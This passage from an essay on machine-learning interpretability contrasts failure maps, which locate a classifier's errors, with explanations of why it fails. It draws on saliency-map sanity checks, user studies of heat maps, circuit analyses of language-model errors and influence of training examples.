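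Suppose a very simple classifier checks an X-ray for two features, the edge of a collapsed lung (x₁) and a chest drain (x₂). Each is 1 if present and 0 if not. The classifier reports a collapsed lung if this score is above 0.5:

score = 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂

A patient with an untreated collapsed lung has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The score is 0.2, so the classifier misses the collapse.

The failure region is "collapsed lungs without a drain", where the error rate is 100%.

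A common attribution method multiplies each feature by its gradient, the rate at which the classifier's score changes with that feature. For this patient, the method gives 0.2 to the lung edge and 0 to the drain. A heat map of these values would highlight the lung, although the classifier missed the collapse because it depends mostly on drains. On an X-ray with a drain, the method gives 0.2 and 0.8, which reveals that dependence. The gradient alone is 0.2 and 0.8 for both X-rays, so it would reveal the dependence in either case. But a real network takes pixels as input, and the missed X-ray has no drain pixels to highlight.

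The formula is the mechanistic explanation. With a real network, a researcher would have to find the activations that respond to drains and trace how they raise the score. The researcher could then copy those activations from an X-ray with a drain into the run on the X-ray the classifier missed, and check whether the output changes to "collapsed lung".

### The argument that location is enough

One could argue that the first kind of answer is all that most people need. The argument has two premises:

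1. Decisions to deploy a classifier, restrict it or hand some inputs to a person depend on its error rates for recognisable kinds of input.
2. Inputs, outputs and correct labels are enough to estimate those rates.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, supports the first premise by noting that people deciding whether to trust a model may care "for which examples" it is right, as well as how often. If the model makes mistakes only where people do too, we should expect no loss from handing control to it. If it makes mistakes on examples that people classify correctly, human supervision may always be worth having.

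Suppose a person would misjudge 10% of the pedestrian classifier's night scenes and 6% of the other images. Leaving every image to the classifier produces 500 errors, leaving every image to the person produces 608, and giving the person only the night scenes produces 460. This calculation doesn't require knowing why the classifier fails at night.

The first premise is weaker when the aim is to repair the classifier. More night photographs would help if the training data had too few, but not if the test labels are wrong or the images are too dark for anyone to classify. A developer can try each remedy and measure the error rate again without explaining the failure. But each attempt may require new data and another training run, so a good guess about the cause is useful.

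A failure map is also less useful when a classifier's inputs will change. Lipton describes a model, published by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. This was correct in the data, because these patients had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would receive less aggressive treatment, and the predictions would no longer hold. A failure map based on the original data would not reveal this problem, since the model was right about these patients. A doctor who knew that the model predicted a lower risk because of asthma would object immediately. Error rates are therefore not always enough, but finding this problem takes only black-box access, since one can submit the same patient's record with and without asthma and compare the predicted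 risks.

The second premise fails when there are no labels. An investigator can still recognise inputs from known failure regions and assume the old error rates apply, but cannot check that assumption or find new regions by counting errors.

### Two classifiers that agree on all the data

The strongest argument against relying on location is a thought experiment. Suppose every X-ray of a collapsed lung in a hospital's data also shows a drain, and no other X-ray does. Suppose also that one classifier responds only to the collapsed lung and another responds only to the drain.

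| X-ray | In the data? | Lung classifier | Drain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | Yes | Right | Right |
| No collapse, no drain | Yes | Right | Right |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | No | Right | Wrong |
| No collapse, drain | No | Right | Wrong |

Both classifiers are right on all the data, so their failure maps are identical and empty. More data of the same kind would not distinguish them. If the hospital uses the classifiers on newly arrived patients, who have no drains yet, one detects every collapse and the other detects none.

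However, an investigator who thinks of drains can tell the classifiers apart with a single X-ray of an untreated collapsed lung. An investigator who hasn't thought of drains might get the idea from an explanation. The data are also unusually tidy. In the collection that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, about a fifth of the collapsed lungs had no drain, so the failure could be found in those data.

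Attribution might not supply the idea either. A drain lies next to the collapsed lung, so a blurred heat map could cover the drain and the lung together and look the same for both classifiers.

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a test in which people see explanations for two models that perform about equally well on validation data, although one contains a bug. The explanations succeed if people choose the model without the bug.

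Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained pairs of classifiers to sort hand X-rays by the patient's stage of growth. For one classifier in each pair, they pasted a hospital tag onto all the training images of children before puberty. To confirm that this classifier had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to images it had placed in other classes and required more than 85% of them to switch to "pre-puberty", compared with less than 10% for a normal classifier. This check needs only black-box access, but the investigator has to know about the tag.

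They then compared the two classifiers' heat maps on images without the tag, since an engineer unaware of the tag might look only at such images. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for three other attribution methods. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods did not reveal the unknown shortcut. The lower scores mean that the maps differed, but an engineer with only one classifier has no second map for comparison, and the maps of two normal classifiers might differ as much.

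On images with the tag, the heat maps highlighted it when the classifier used it as a shortcut, but they also tended to highlight it when the classifier ignored it. An engineer could therefore easily blame a harmless tag. The maps' similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81 for the classifier with the shortcut and 0.46 to 0.61 for the normal one.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations when the shortcut is unknown, and concludes more optimistically that some methods may be effective.

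### Whether attribution helps people find errors

A heat map can help find errors only if it depends on what the classifier has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether heat maps do, by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and by training networks on shuffled labels. The maps changed for plain gradients and for Grad-CAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps with random weights as with trained ones. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which does not use the classifier.

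*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the results depend on the data. When the researchers built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. The checks are a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the classifier and still give people no useful information.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) trained a classifier on pictures of birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. The classifier then labelled 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal it had seen against them, and the heat maps correctly highlighted the background. In a related study, 54 people saw heat maps for dog-breed classifiers and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend selling each one. The median was 3 or 4 for a normal classifier and 2 or 3 for one that relied on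 backgrounds, depending on the attribution method. A classifier trained on wrong labels received medians of 1 or 2, but mostly because people saw that its predictions were wrong.

The 2022 study included a similar test with 200 people, some of whom the researchers had warned about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings:

| What people saw besides predictions | Normal, no warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
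|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations seem to have raised some doubt, since people without them rated the faulty classifier as highly as the normal one. But a median of 3 is the middle of the scale, and only people with both a warning and concept scores rejected the classifier. Someone has to name the suspected concept before using concept scores, so they are better for testing a hypothesis than for forming one.

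Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 online participants for a different kind of test. In each of three rounds, people studied five images with the classifier's outputs and, in most groups, heat maps, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without heat maps. The table shows how often they were right in the last round.

| Task | No explanation | Range for six attribution methods |
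|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, with a background shortcut | 62.9% | 67.9% to 84.1% |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6% | 79.5% to 86.3% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes, half misclassified | 58.8% | 54.1% to 62.6% |

Attribution helped people notice that the first classifier relied on the background. It made no significant difference on the fox task, which was chosen to study failures in a strong classifier. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows where to look but not what the classifier responds to there. For example, a highlighted ear doesn't show whether its shape, width or colour mattered. The methods helped less when the highlighted areas looked alike in the two classes, which supports this explanation.

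In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, which includes this line of work, Fel (2024) concludes that attribution is enough to find biases in simple settings but is of little use in complex ones. One of Fel's responses is CRAFT, a method that extracts the concepts a network uses and scores their importance.

One might blame inaccurate heat maps for these results, but Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, found that accurate ones are often not enough either. Their 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify line graphs. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, and the rest of the line had similar ups and downs. A heat map marked the decisive stretch with varying accuracy:

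| Overlap between heat map and decisive stretch | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Even with perfect heat maps, some people predicted very well while others did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Most could not name the pattern, and some who predicted well described the wrong one. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, so small improvements in an attribution method's accuracy may not matter to its users. The task was deliberately artificial so that people could not rely on what they knew about the subject.

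Letting people ask questions about an explanation might help when a picture alone doesn't. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people a flawed model that predicts bicycle rentals, with graphs of how each feature affects its predictions. Some could question a chatbot about the graphs, while others had a page of written answers. When asked to pick the range of a feature where the model was badly wrong, the chatbot group was right 34% of the time and the other group 31%, which was not a significant difference. Guessing would have been right 17% of the time. Both groups made better predictions than the model, but the study can't show whether the explanations helped, because both groups had also received feedback on the model's mistakes and there was no group without assistance.

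### Whether mechanisms predict errors

Mechanistic interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that performs a particular task. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports circuits for individual classes in image classifiers and circuits behind typographic attacks, in which writing in a picture misleads CLIP. It also uses circuits to correct harmful behaviour. Results like these could explain a failure and help repair it.

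But a circuit that explains a network's successes may not explain its errors. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with prompts such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". They took four circuits found by different methods, and for each one kept only the circuit and replaced all other activations with averages. The circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the full model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

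The circuits did not reproduce most of the model's errors. Because the two names were the only possible answers in this test, a circuit that failed to reproduce an error gave the correct answer.

An overall agreement score hides a circuit's failure to reproduce a model's errors, just as overall accuracy hides a failure region. In one test set, the model made 225 errors on 26,000 prompts. A circuit that reproduced 99.5% of the correct answers and 15% of the errors would still agree with the model 98.8% of the time. Rarity doesn't fully explain why circuits reproduce errors less well. On a set of science questions where another model was wrong 38% of the time, a circuit reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices and 54.4% of its errors. Some gaps shrank when the researchers compared only answers that the model had chosen by similar margins, so the gaps arise partly because models tend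 to choose wrong answers by small margins.

Restoring some of the omitted components raised the share of reproduced errors on held-out prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, while the figure for correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. The researchers needed a collection of known errors to choose those components, so they had to locate the failures before they could explain them.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, worked in the opposite direction and used known mechanisms to predict errors on unlabelled inputs. In one of their five tasks, a language model judges whether a price lies between two limits. It handles dollars well but makes more mistakes when the prompt uses another currency. Their best method works as follows:

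1. Find the internal activations that represent the key intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit, using examples that the model gets right.
2. Run the model on a new input and copy those activations.
3. Insert them into runs on several familiar inputs.
4. Predict that the new answer is correct if the outputs of these runs consistently match it.

If the outputs don't match, the model probably reached its answer another way, which makes an error more likely. On unfamiliar inputs, this method improved the average AUC for predicting correctness by 13.84% over earlier methods, such as using the model's confidence.

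This result is the best evidence that an explanation can partly replace missing labels. The method still requires labelled examples of the familiar kind and a task whose mechanism researchers have worked out. It also predicts errors one input at a time, so someone would have to find out what the suspicious inputs have in common.

Few practical tasks meet these conditions. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful mechanistic explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. The mechanisms behind AI agents' failures in realistic settings remain largely unknown.

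### Borderline cases

The evidence that would refute an answer is a better guide to whether it locates a failure or explains it than the access a method needs to the classifier. Spotlight and PlaneSpot read a classifier's activations, but they return groups of inputs that supposedly have high error rates. New labelled inputs can show that a group's error rate is no higher than average, so these methods locate failures without explaining what the activations do.

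**Training examples.** A claim that a training example influenced a prediction is about where the prediction came from, and it doesn't fit any of the three kinds. The direct test is to remove the example and retrain the classifier. InfEmbed uses such influences to form slices, so its final output shows where the classifier fails, but the influences can also suggest why.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) illustrates this with a model that should learn to add two numbers. The second number is zero in all but one of the training examples. With a penalty λ on large weights, the model's prediction for the input (0, t) is tc²/(c² + λ), where c is the second number in the exceptional example. If c and λ are both 1, the prediction for (0, 4) is 2 instead of 4. The entire prediction comes from that one example, which suggests adding more like it. With nine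 copies of the example in the training set, the prediction would be 3.6.

An influential image may contain many things, so Bacha and George also calculate which of its regions mattered. They report that this revealed shortcuts that ordinary attribution had missed. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trace the influence of training examples through a model's internal features, including for chest X-rays. In a test with questions about images, removing the 256 most influential features changed 38.3% of one model's answers, while removing the 256 most active features changed 8.3%. Removing features changes the model's internal computation, so this part of their explanation is mechanistic.

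A **counterfactual input** is a copy of an input with one thing changed, such as an X-ray with the drain edited out. If the classifier's output changes, the drain affected it. This attributes the output to the drain using only black-box access and no labels. One pair is evidence about only one X-ray, but many pairs show how often the drain affects the output. With correct labels, they also show how often removing the drain causes an error. The edit must not leave visible or hidden traces, since the classifier might respond to those instead.

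Someone also has to choose what to change and then interpret the result. Colin and colleagues cite an experiment in which neither counterfactual nor concept-based explanations helped people identify the features that biased a classifier.

**Classifiers built from prototypes.** MMD-critic uses prototypes to summarise data, but some classifiers, such as ProtoPNet, use them to reach decisions. They compare parts of an input with stored prototypes and add up the weighted similarities. Showing the prototypes and similarities is a partial mechanistic explanation because it describes a real step of the computation. But the network calculates the similarities from its own embedding, so if a patch resembles a prototype that contains both a drain and the edge of a lung, the user can't tell which of the two made it similar.

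### Whether examples count as explanations

Lipton divides interpretability into transparency, or how a model works, and post-hoc interpretability, or the useful information people can extract from the model afterwards. Explanation by example is post-hoc. A system might report that it classified a tumour as malignant because the tumour resembles certain others, much as doctors refer to earlier cases. Bacha and George list prototypes and criticisms among example-based explanations. By contrast, the 2018 paper on Fisher kernels treats MMD-critic only as a way to explore data.

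Part of the disagreement arises because the two sides mean different kinds of examples. Lipton's examples are the nearest neighbours according to the model's activations, so they depend on the model. The basic form of MMD-critic would choose the same prototypes and criticisms even if all the classifier's weights were random, so by the standard of the 2018 sanity checks, its choices can't explain the classifier. A failure map passes that check because a classifier with random weights would make different errors.

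A failure map can pass its tests without being an explanation. Lipton asks researchers who claim interpretability to state which kind they mean and show that their method achieves it. He also warns that post-hoc explanations can be plausible but misleading. Colin and colleagues count people as understanding a classifier if they can predict its outputs on new inputs.

By that standard, a failure map explains some failures but not others. Suppose someone who knows the correct labels uses the map to predict a classifier's outputs. They can predict every miss by the drain classifier, because it misses every collapsed lung without a drain. For the pedestrian classifier at night, their best guess is still that each output is correct, since 70% are. The map helps them estimate how many night scenes the classifier will get wrong, but not which ones.
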